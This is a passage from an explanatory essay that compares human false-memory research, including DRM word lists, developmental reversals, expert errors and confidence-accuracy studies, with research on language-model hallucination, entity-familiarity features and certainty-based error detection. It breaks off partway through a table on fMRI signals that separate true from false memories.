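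The models were under some pressure to answer, since the prompt told them to choose an option. They could often tell that a paragraph was fictional when asked directly, but they were much less likely to choose "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist" when the researchers added it as a fifth option. GPT-OSS had the same problem in PhantomBench.

### Features for known and unknown names

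Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for a signal that distinguishes names they know from names they don't. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature got a score:

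separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A score near 1 identifies a known-name feature, or an unknown-name feature if the subtraction is reversed. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One unknown-name feature was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". This small model could therefore distinguish a real title from one with a single word changed.

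In 2025, circuit tracing, a method for following how features affect one another, showed that "can't answer" features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. For example, the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because that unfamiliar name doesn't activate the "known answer" features.

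If this is how the model decides whether to answer, it should answer wrongly when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write, and some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

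To test whether such features cause the behaviour, researchers strengthened or weakened them and recorded what happened.

| Model and question | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown names | Strengthen the unknown-name feature | Almost always declined |
| Gemma 2 2B, the same questions | Strengthen the known-name feature | Declined slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 2B, the same questions | Remove the unknown-name feature's direction from the weights | Declined much less often |
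| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen the "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken the "known answer" features | Sometimes gave an uncertain reply |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen the "unknown name" features | Did not decline |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a paper by Karpathy | Strongly weaken the "known answer" features | Eventually declined |

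Ferrando and colleagues also found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of Gemma attend less to the name. Those parts normally retrieve facts about the name, so the feature may affect what the model can retrieve as well as whether it declines to answer.

The interventions show that these features influence whether a model answers, but the features are probably only part of the mechanism. The Gemma experiments added a signal about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, and the changes to Claude also had to be large. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. Strengthening the unknown-name signal was enough to make Gemma, but not Claude, decline to answer about a famous basketball player. The Karpathy error is also a single case.

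*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains when a name seems unfamiliar will also abstain more often on obscure but real people and places. This fits the PhantomBench results, in which models treated rare and invented concepts similarly.

The known-name features look like a mechanical version of cue familiarity, since in both a familiar name substitutes for knowledge of the fact. But they may not explain most of the PhantomBench errors. An invented term made of real parts could activate these features by mistake, but then the model should usually also answer that the term exists, which GPT-OSS and the Gemini models rarely did. Their errors fit better with a signal that marks the term as unfamiliar but has too little influence on the answer.

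### Is it a wish to impress, or training to help?

A wish to look good clearly affects overclaiming, since people overclaim more when they try to impress and less when they know they could be caught. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because people also overclaim in anonymous questionnaires, and overclaiming is linked more to sincere self-deception than to deliberate impression management. Taking an easy quiz also makes people overclaim more, though it gives them no new reason to show off.

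The closest equivalent to social desirability in models is training them to give helpful answers, which can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The gap between the two kinds of PhantomBench question is consistent with this, because a user who asks what a term means seems to want a definition. The wide range of BullshitBench scores also suggests that training matters, though not training for helpfulness in particular.

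But models invent answers even without this training. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when it continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format. A sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport, so naming one is a good prediction even if the model has no information about the person. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which had no assistant training, matched other models' invented answers about as often as the trained versions did.

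Training for helpfulness therefore can't be what first causes models to invent answers, although it may make them do so more often. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with tools built for the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining seems to produce both the tendency to complete the sentence and a signal for unfamiliar names, and later training seems to teach the model to decline when that signal is strong enough. People who overclaim usually seem to have some feeling of knowing, even if it is mistaken, but a base model can name a sport for Michael Batkin without any internal sign that it knows who he is.

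## Does knowing more produce more false memories?

A young child who hears *bed*, *rest* and *tired* may not connect them with *sleep* as readily as an adult does. If associations or themes cause people to falsely remember hearing *sleep*, children should make this error less often than adults. Psychologists call this pattern a developmental reversal because most kinds of memory error become rarer as children grow up.

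### From age five to eighteen

Howe, Wimmer and colleagues (2009), in *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children's and Adults' Memory Illusions*, tested 250 children aged about 5, 7 and 11, along with 60 university students. An experimenter read each person twelve lists of 14 words. Six were DRM lists, and the other six each contained words from one category, such as fruit. After each list, people circled pairs of letters for 30 seconds and then recalled the words aloud.

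| Age | List words recalled | Lures recalled | Lures as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 14% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 30% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 11 | 43% | 34% | 5.3% |
| 18 | 67% | 41% | 4.2% |

The students recalled the lure almost three times as often as the youngest children, but they also recalled more of the real words, about 9.4 per list compared with 2.5. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a recalled word was the lure, ignoring any other wrong words. That chance did not rise with age, so although older participants had more false memories, each word they recalled was no less reliable.

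The review *Developmental reversals in false memory* (2008), by Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci, explains that the result was surprising because earlier research had found that people become less prone to memory errors between early childhood and young adulthood. Much expert testimony in cases involving child witnesses relied on that finding. Many studies have since found the reversal with DRM lists. In one that Coburn and colleagues describe, 11-year-olds had more false memories than 6-year-olds, both immediately and two or three days later.

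Children are usually more vulnerable than adults when the false detail comes from someone else. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* lists several reasons, including weaker source monitoring, a tendency to say yes and a wish to please adults. But this trend can reverse. In *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016) asked 20 adults what they associated with details of a robbery, such as a pistol. They then made a video that included the most common associates, such as a hat and a black jacket, but no pistol. When the researchers later suggested missing details such as the pistol, older children and adults accepted them more often than 6- and 7-year-olds did. In three further experiments, acceptance also rose with age.

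### Better gist or faster associations?

Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the reversal to gist, the overall theme of a list. Young children understand each word but are worse at extracting the gist, so it misleads them less. Mark Howe's associative-activation theory attributes the reversal to links between words, without a separate theme. As children learn more, they form more of these links, and activation spreads along them faster and with less effort. In *What is false memory development the development of?*, his 2008 reply to the review, Howe questioned whether better gist extraction drives the change.

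In *Explaining developmental reversals in false memory* (2007), children aged 6, 10 and 14 studied lists of words and then took a test with the same missing words. False memories increased with age when the list words were related in meaning, but decreased when children could not relate them. This rules out the idea that older children simply say "yes" more often. It doesn't distinguish between the two theories, since related words usually share both a theme and associations.

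Howe and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying backward associative strength. The false recall rate was 35% for lists with high backward strength and 15% for lists with low. The difference appeared in 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and students, but not in 5-year-olds, as expected if the youngest children don't yet activate these links automatically.

Howe and colleagues also told half the people the theme of each list in advance, which should help anyone who has trouble finding the gist. The labels raised false recall from 26% to 35% for category lists but only from 26% to 27% for DRM lists. They argue that a category name is itself associated with the lure, so the label added activation. But even without labels, the category lists produced as many false memories as the DRM lists despite having lower average backward strength. Something else must have raised false recall for the category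 lists, and gist is an obvious candidate.

The evidence for association is also limited to recall. Chang and colleagues found that backward associative strength matters most for recall in adults too. Gist may matter more for recognition.

Changing the material can remove the reversal. Howe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which using pictures lowered false recall and eliminated the age differences without affecting true recall. They say pictures reduce associative processing. In an online thesaurus of memory research, Arnould lists another exception, in which children had more false memories than adults when the material had an obvious theme. Perhaps an obvious theme helps children get the gist they would otherwise miss, while adults are still better at checking what they remember.

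### Experts and their own subjects

Adults differ from children in much more than knowledge, so comparing experts with other people of the same age comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) gave 40 undergraduates a list of eleven animal names that are also names of American football teams, such as *dolphins*, *broncos* and *bears*. The list left out three other team names, *eagles*, *panthers* and *cardinals*. The students also studied a list of body parts, and recalled both lists after a ten-minute break.

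The 20 students who knew most about football recalled more of the studied animals than the other 20, but also falsely recalled more of the three missing ones. The two groups did not differ on body parts, so the football experts didn't just have better memories or looser standards in general. Pansky, Oren and colleagues (2018) describe a similar result for investment experts, who recalled more of the investment terms they had studied but also more terms they had not studied.

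Experts' extra errors don't necessarily mean they remember the list less well. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, tested fans of American football and ice hockey on team logos. Fans called more logos from their own sport old, whether or not they had studied them, but distinguished studied from unstudied logos equally well in both sports. The researchers call this a shift in criterion. As with DRM lures, a rise in familiarity would produce the same pattern. The researchers suggest this happened because fans could not tell whether a logo was familiar from the experiment or from years of watching games. With photos of games, which were less familiar, fans remembered their own sport better.

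Interest in a topic may increase false memories independently of knowledge. Ciara Greene and Anthony O'Connell asked 489 people whether they remembered eight news events, four on the topic that interested them most and four on the one that interested them least. One event in each set was invented. Deasy's *Knowing too much* (2016) reports that 25% of people remembered the invented event on the interesting topic and 10% the one on the dull topic. The published paper, *Not strange but not true* (2017), reports that interest doubled false memories even after controlling for knowledge.

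Deasy also reports that people who knew more about a topic had almost twice as many false memories of it. But the researchers measured knowledge by how many real events people said they remembered. Someone who readily says "I remember" would score high on both measures, which is the problem the overclaiming questionnaire was designed to solve.

### Do larger models repeat more falsehoods?

Larger models learn more from their training text, so a similar reversal seems possible. The reversal doesn't appear when a DRM list is in the prompt, since larger models reject lures almost perfectly. Questions that a model must answer from its weights are a better test.

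*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

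Lin and colleagues call answers like this "imitative falsehoods", because they are common in the text the model learned to predict. A small model may avoid one because it hasn't learned the superstition, or because it says very little, since the test counts irrelevant replies and "I don't know" as truthful. The larger models gave more informative answers, much as older children recall more real words along with more lures.

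The test was somewhat biased against the largest GPT-3, because the researchers dropped questions that this model consistently got right and kept 437 that it didn't. But the GPT-Neo/J family showed the same trend, and the researchers hadn't used its errors to select questions. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions was not the problem.

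These errors still only loosely resemble DRM errors, because a model's training text can contain the bad-luck answer, whereas nobody reads out *sleep* during a DRM experiment. A model that repeats a superstition is more like a person who accepts misinformation.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, list TruthfulQA among tasks on which accuracy falls as models grow but then rises again. They tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on eleven other tasks on which larger models had seemed to do worse. Accuracy followed this U-shape on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose steadily on one. They suggest, but did not test, that a small model can do neither the intended task nor an easier, distracting one, a medium-sized model does the easier one instead, and a large model can ignore it.

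Training after the first stage also affects accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. OpenAI had not checked whether that later training included TruthfulQA questions. By contrast, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that feedback training lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by an average of 25%, with most of the loss coming from the initial fine-tuning on example answers.

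### Larger and specialised models on invented terms

In PhantomBench, where every concept is invented, errors first fell and then rose as models got larger. The table shows the share of questions that models answered as if the concept were real.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: what does it mean? | Entities: where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8% | 22.8% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
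| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1% | 8.9% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 23.9% | 36.2% |

The larger Llama model was slightly better than the smaller one at denying that an invented term existed, yet it explained such terms almost twice as often. Like GPT-OSS, it often explained terms whose existence it would deny if asked directly. The smaller Llama may have explained fewer invented terms partly because it is generally more cautious.

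These models differ in more than size. The two Llama models come from different releases, and developers may train large and small models differently after pretraining. The rise at the large end of the Qwen family depends on a single model.

Specialised training had mixed effects. Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with the general models they were built on, using invented terms from each specialised model's field.

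| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

If knowledge of a field were enough to cause these errors, MedGemma should have made more of them too. The two increases could come from stronger associations within the field, as in the football experts, or from training that made the models less likely to decline to answer. Testing SaulLM on invented medical terms would help separate these explanations, as the list of body parts did for the football experts.

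### Knowing less or guessing more?

A model's number of wrong answers depends on how much it doesn't know and how often it answers anyway. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured the two separately for the testing company Artificial Analysis. They asked models 6,000 difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software, without web search, and told them that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions:

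hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

A third score, the index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so accuracy minus the index gives the percentage of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2. The model therefore answered 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The table uses the same arithmetic wherever a figure was missing, including for two models from earlier in 2026 whose scores come from Artificial Analysis.

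| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, and also more than twice as many wrong ones. That resembles the developmental reversal, but Claude Fable 5.2 does not fit the pattern. It gave far more correct answers than Haiku and fewer wrong ones, on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy.

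Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is still about twice Haiku's, but the two rates cover different questions. Haiku's covers the 84% that it did not get right, while Fable's covers only the hardest 21% or so. A model that knows a lot about a subject may also have more material for a plausible wrong answer.

A model can know a lot and still have a low rate, though. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates on the revised test, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On the original test, a model that never answered would have had an index of 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

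Models of similar size and knowledge can also differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the people, places and other subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. *Know2Guess* (2026) found a similar contrast between two 8-billion-parameter models. Qwen 3 abstained on every question it should have declined, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 abstained on only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

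Training can change this willingness to guess. *TruthRL* (2025) compared several training methods on factual questions, including some so hard that almost no method produced a right answer. Most of the models hallucinated heavily on the hard questions. Models trained with a reward that treats abstentions differently from wrong answers rarely did, and they had the highest overall accuracy.

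## Can confidence separate false memories and hallucinations from true answers?

A language model that abstains when it is unsure is more reliable only if it tends to be less sure of its wrong answers than its right ones. The same is true of a witness who reports only what they feel certain of. Both make some errors as confidently as they give right answers.

### When confidence misleads people

Courts rely on confident eyewitnesses, but research has given conflicting results on whether they should. In *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, Roediger, Wixted and Desoto describe studies in which confident memories were more accurate, no more accurate or even less accurate than doubtful ones.

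Roediger and DeSoto (2014), in *Confidence and memory*, produced all three results with one procedure. They used lists of words from a category, such as birds, because a category list can have many lures while a DRM list has one. People heard 150 words from ten categories. Each list left out the five members that people most often name when asked for examples. After an unrelated task, people judged 300 words as old or new and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Masset and Kepecs, in *Resolving the reversal paradox of memory confidence*, explain that the 150 new words were 50 strongly related, 50 weakly related and 50 unrelated words.

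One way to analyse such data is to correlate each word's average confidence rating with the share of people who judged the word correctly. DeSoto (2011), in *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt*, gives these correlations from an early report of the work. The correlation was 0.70 for the studied words but −0.54 for the 50 typical words missing from the lists, so people tended to be wrong more often about the lures they judged more confidently. The correlation across all the words was 0.29, a weak positive figure that hides both patterns.

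DeSoto then ran a similar experiment with 44 students and twelve categories. Each student heard ten of the twenty words in each category, and the other ten served as related lures. A second group heard the opposite halves. Before the test, the students spent five minutes listing US presidents.

| | Studied words | Related lures | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called old | 73% | 39% | 10% |
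| Average confidence when called old | 82.6 | 62.7 | 52.7 |
| Average confidence when called new | 51.1 | 55.8 | 62.7 |
| Were more confident students more accurate? | Yes (0.68) | No clear relation (0.23) | Yes (0.55) |
| Was each student more accurate when more confident? | Yes (0.73) | The reverse (−0.21) | No clear relation (0.16) |

For the related lures, confidence did not track accuracy on one measure, and on the other, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. The comparison between students is less certain, because the difference between 0.23 and 0.55 could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

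Students were surer when they said "old" to words from the categories they had heard than when they said "new". That habit is enough to produce the reversal, because "old" is always right for a studied word and always wrong for a lure. It gives a positive correlation for the studied words and a negative one for the related lures. A person taking the test doesn't know which words are lures, so the more practical comparison is among all the words that students called old. There, confidence averaged about 20 points higher for real memories than for false memories of related words. But when students had to tell studied words from related lures, answers given with the highest confidence were right only about 80% of the time.

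Students falsely recognised a lure more often when it was a word that people readily name as an example of the category, and this held after DeSoto adjusted for how common the word is in print.

Other experiments show the same pattern. *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* reports positive correlations between the two for studied words by three measures, but zero or negative correlations for unstudied words from the same categories. In *Processes leading to confidence and accuracy in sentence recognition*, some test sentences could be mistaken for studied ones because a synonym might have replaced a word. High confidence went with low accuracy for these sentences, but with high accuracy for ordinary ones.

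### Confidence follows agreement

Masset and Kepecs argue that these reversals can arise without a separate, faulty process. Suppose a person's confidence depends on how far a word's familiarity is from the criterion for saying "old", which was 0.5 in the first section. A lure with a familiarity of −1 gets a confident, correct "new", a lure near 0.5 gets hesitant answers of both kinds, and a lure at 2 gets a confident, wrong "old". For lures above the criterion, greater familiarity makes people both more confident and less accurate, because they are responding sensibly to misleading evidence.

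Some lures were consistently more misleading than others, as the explanation requires. Roediger and DeSoto tested different groups of people in two experiments, and the accuracy for each strongly related lure correlated at 0.72 between the two experiments. Accuracy for unrelated words did not correlate significantly, so errors on those were closer to random slips.

The psychologist Asher Koriat found the same thing with general knowledge. In Koriat (2008), people were more confident in right answers than wrong ones on questions that most people answered correctly, but more confident in wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat (2018) extended this to 16 experiments with two-option questions on several topics. Confidence was high when nearly everyone got a question right or nearly everyone got it wrong, and lower in between.

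Koriat argues that people cannot directly check whether an answer is true, so they base their confidence on cues such as how quickly the answer comes and how consistently they arrive at it. The answer most people give comes faster, and the same person is more likely to choose it again. Since most people are right about most things, these cues usually point to the truth. They fail on questions where many people favor the same wrong answer.

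Checking whether a language model repeats its answer works much like Koriat's second cue.

### Three ways to measure a model's certainty

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, or to just the answer's first token. Another is how the probability is spread over the possible tokens, for example the gap between the two most likely ones. Both measures can make a model look less certain than it is, because it may divide its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy".

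The third measure, semantic entropy, avoids this by comparing meanings. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes the steps: draw several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into five groups of two, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. The table uses invented numbers to show how the three measures would score a right answer, a strong associative error and a blind guess.

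| Answer | Probability | Lead over runner-up | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, well learned | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Stable associative error | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Blind guess | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.61 |

All three measures detect guesses but miss associative errors. If training has tied the wrong name strongly to the question, the model gives that name a high probability. Repeated answers come from the same probabilities, so they mostly give the same name. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out that semantic entropy was only meant to detect errors that change between samples. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that don't change "stubborn hallucinations".

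Combining token probabilities with repeated sampling can catch some errors that either would miss alone. *DECK* (2026) sorts hallucinations by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer and whether it gives the words a high probability. Token probabilities can flag a wrong answer that the model repeats but gives a low probability, and repeated sampling can flag one that has a high probability but changes each time. Neither flags an "entrenched" error, which is both probable and repeated. A second model asked to judge the answer may also miss the error if it has the same gap in its knowledge. But models don't always share repeated errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that the same prompt can produce a repeated error in one model and varying errors in another.

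### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model might be certain of a wrong answer just because it never learned the right one. To rule this out, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model had already shown it could answer. It tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

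The researchers first asked each question six times, once with the model always choosing its most probable token and five times with some randomness. A model that answered correctly all six times counted as knowing the answer, and one that never answered correctly counted as not knowing it. They set aside the fewer than 6% of questions that fell in between. By this test, the models knew about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers.

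The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, while others imitated a hesitant user or an ordinary request for help. One contained spelling mistakes and a story about a weak student who only needed to pass. Depending on the model and prompt, the models now gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. When told to be truthful, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Gemma had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but now called it a pentagon.

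These look like associative errors, although Simhi and colleagues did not measure associations. The new wording may not be the only cause of the errors, because the prompts for the six original attempts included three solved examples and the new prompts included only one.

They counted an error as certain if the model's certainty was above a cut-off, which they set for each measure at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of errors were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, about 40% of errors were certain by token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. Mistral got about 9% of the known questions wrong with realistic prompts, so it made certain errors on roughly 4% of them by the first measure and 2% by the second.

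When the scores overlap, any cut-off will leave some errors on the wrong side, so these percentages alone don't identify a special kind of error. Comparing prompts gives better evidence. When the researchers changed the realistic prompt, Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped by 41% across prompts, compared with 14% for same-sized random sets of its errors. The same questions tended to mislead the model each time, just as the same lures misled both groups in Roediger and DeSoto's experiments.

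Further training and greater size did not remove the problem. About a fifth of the base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B made errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar results using a prompt in the voice of a child with a school project. The two papers share most of their models and methods, so neither independently confirms the other.

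Simhi and colleagues classify hallucinations by knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

An "uninformed guess" can be a falsehood that the model memorised from its training text, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

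The researchers tested the distinction between knowing and not knowing with a technique called steering. They averaged the model's internal activity over wrong answers and over right ones, then added the difference to its activity as it answered. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on known questions and less than 8% of those on unknown ones. This supports the division into two groups, but it doesn't establish what the model knew in any one case. Most errors on known questions remained, and the model may have known some of the answers classed as unknown.

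The researchers also tested ways to catch the errors. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well overall but missed many of the confident errors the model made despite knowing the answer. Prompting the model to reflect worked worst on these errors. The best existing method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. When Simhi and colleagues raised the share of confident errors in the probe's training examples to 65%, it beat the existing methods by only 1% to 5%, and the problem remained mostly unsolved.

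### What models report about their own confidence

The models in that study are small and old by current standards. Hu and colleagues asked four larger models for their confidence on the scientist questions. Hu and colleagues report these averages on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts that gave only the two names:

| Model | Reasoning | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
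| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 72.2 | 62.5 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 88.1 | 74.2 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 84.9 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 92.8 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 97.4 | 76.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 99.2 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 90.8 | 83.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 91.1 | 81.3 | 9.8 |

Models were usually less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but a confidence cut-off that works for one model would not work for another. GPT-5.2 was more confident in its wrong answers than Claude at low effort was in its right ones. More reasoning widened the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers for three models but narrowed it for Gemini, which became much more confident in its wrong answers.

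Hu and colleagues measured how much the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, which averages don't show. They tested a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.528, and another method that compares repeated answers scored 0.580. The format may explain part of the difficulty, because even a model that guesses will often repeat itself when it has only two names to choose from. A method that checked the answer against both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987, but it relied on outside evidence rather than the model's certainty.

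Readers usually see only the wording of an answer, which is even less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but hedging separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the confidence reported by a model that runs on Apple devices averaged about 99%, which leaves almost no room to distinguish one answer from another.

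Confidence can also fail to separate errors from correct answers in newer models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several models on deciding whether text contained hallucinations. For two GPT-6 models, both errors and correct decisions were most common at the highest level of confidence. But another model, clef, made only 10% of its errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

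Models' confidence also varies with the kind of error. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they reasoned about a question. Answers classed as hallucinations had an average confidence of 0.837 before and 0.758 after, higher than answers classed as failures of reasoning or gaps in knowledge.

### What a cut-off removes and what it leaves

Certainty is still useful on average. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 100 are scattered errors and 100 are stable associative errors. A system shows only the answers above a certainty cut-off, which keeps 90% of the right answers, 10% of the scattered errors and 70% of the associative ones. The last row of the table shows a stricter cut-off, assuming that certainty is normally distributed with the same spread for each kind of answer.

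| | Right | Scattered errors | Associative errors | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| First cut-off | 720 | 10 | 70 | 10% |
| Stricter cut-off | 560 | 2 | 41 | 7% |

The first cut-off halves the error rate and discards 80 right answers, but seven in eight of the remaining errors are associative. The stricter cut-off discards another 160 right answers and lowers the error rate by only three more points, because few scattered errors are left to remove.

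Under the same assumptions, certainty separates right answers from scattered errors with an AUROC of 0.96 and from associative errors with an AUROC of 0.70. The combined score for all the errors, 0.83, would hide this difference, and someone who saw only that score might conclude that certainty works fairly well on both kinds.

Real results also support the view that certainty helps on average. *HalluScan* (2026) sorted 600 responses into eight equal groups by one detector's confidence. Hallucinations made up 73% of the least confident group and 36% of the most confident. Some of that difference comes from the subject, since 93% of answers about science contained hallucinations but only 2.5% of those about common sense did. In the study of the Apple model, comparing five answers to the same factual question gave an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best measure based on a single answer. Simhi and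 colleagues found that 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were above the cut-off, so a system could have withheld the other 57% to 91%.

How much certainty measures help depends on the mix of errors, which may be changing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that as models learn to express uncertainty, most of their remaining errors are confident ones, which certainty measures are least able to detect.

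The worked example assumes that associative errors are made with more confidence than other errors, which is plausible but needs a direct test. DeSoto could rank the lures by how readily people name them and compare that ranking with how often students falsely recognised each one. For models, researchers could measure how strongly each wrong answer is associated with its question, then check whether stronger associations produce more confident errors.

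## Do brains and networks carry signals that expose a false memory?

Confidence checks miss confident errors. Brain activity, or the activity inside a model, might still differ between true and false answers held with equal confidence. Researchers have used brain scanners and scalp electrodes to look for such a difference in people. In open language models, they can read the internal activity directly.

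### A trace of what people really saw

People who remember hearing *bed* did hear it, but nobody read *sleep* aloud. According to the sensory reactivation hypothesis, a true memory therefore reactivates some of the brain areas that first processed the sight or sound, and a false memory reactivates them less.

Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, tested this in twelve Harvard students with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. The students studied sets of nine similar abstract shapes, then judged studied shapes, related new shapes that resembled a studied set, and unrelated new shapes. They called 63.7% of the studied shapes, 55.6% of the related ones and 26.2% of the unrelated ones old. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.21 for telling studied shapes from related ones.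 Confidence would not have helped distinguish them, since the students were sure of 48% of their answers about studied shapes and 46% about related shapes.

Their brain activity did differ, but only in the areas that process visual information first.

| Visual areas | Studied shape, called old | Related shape, called old | Studied shape, called new |
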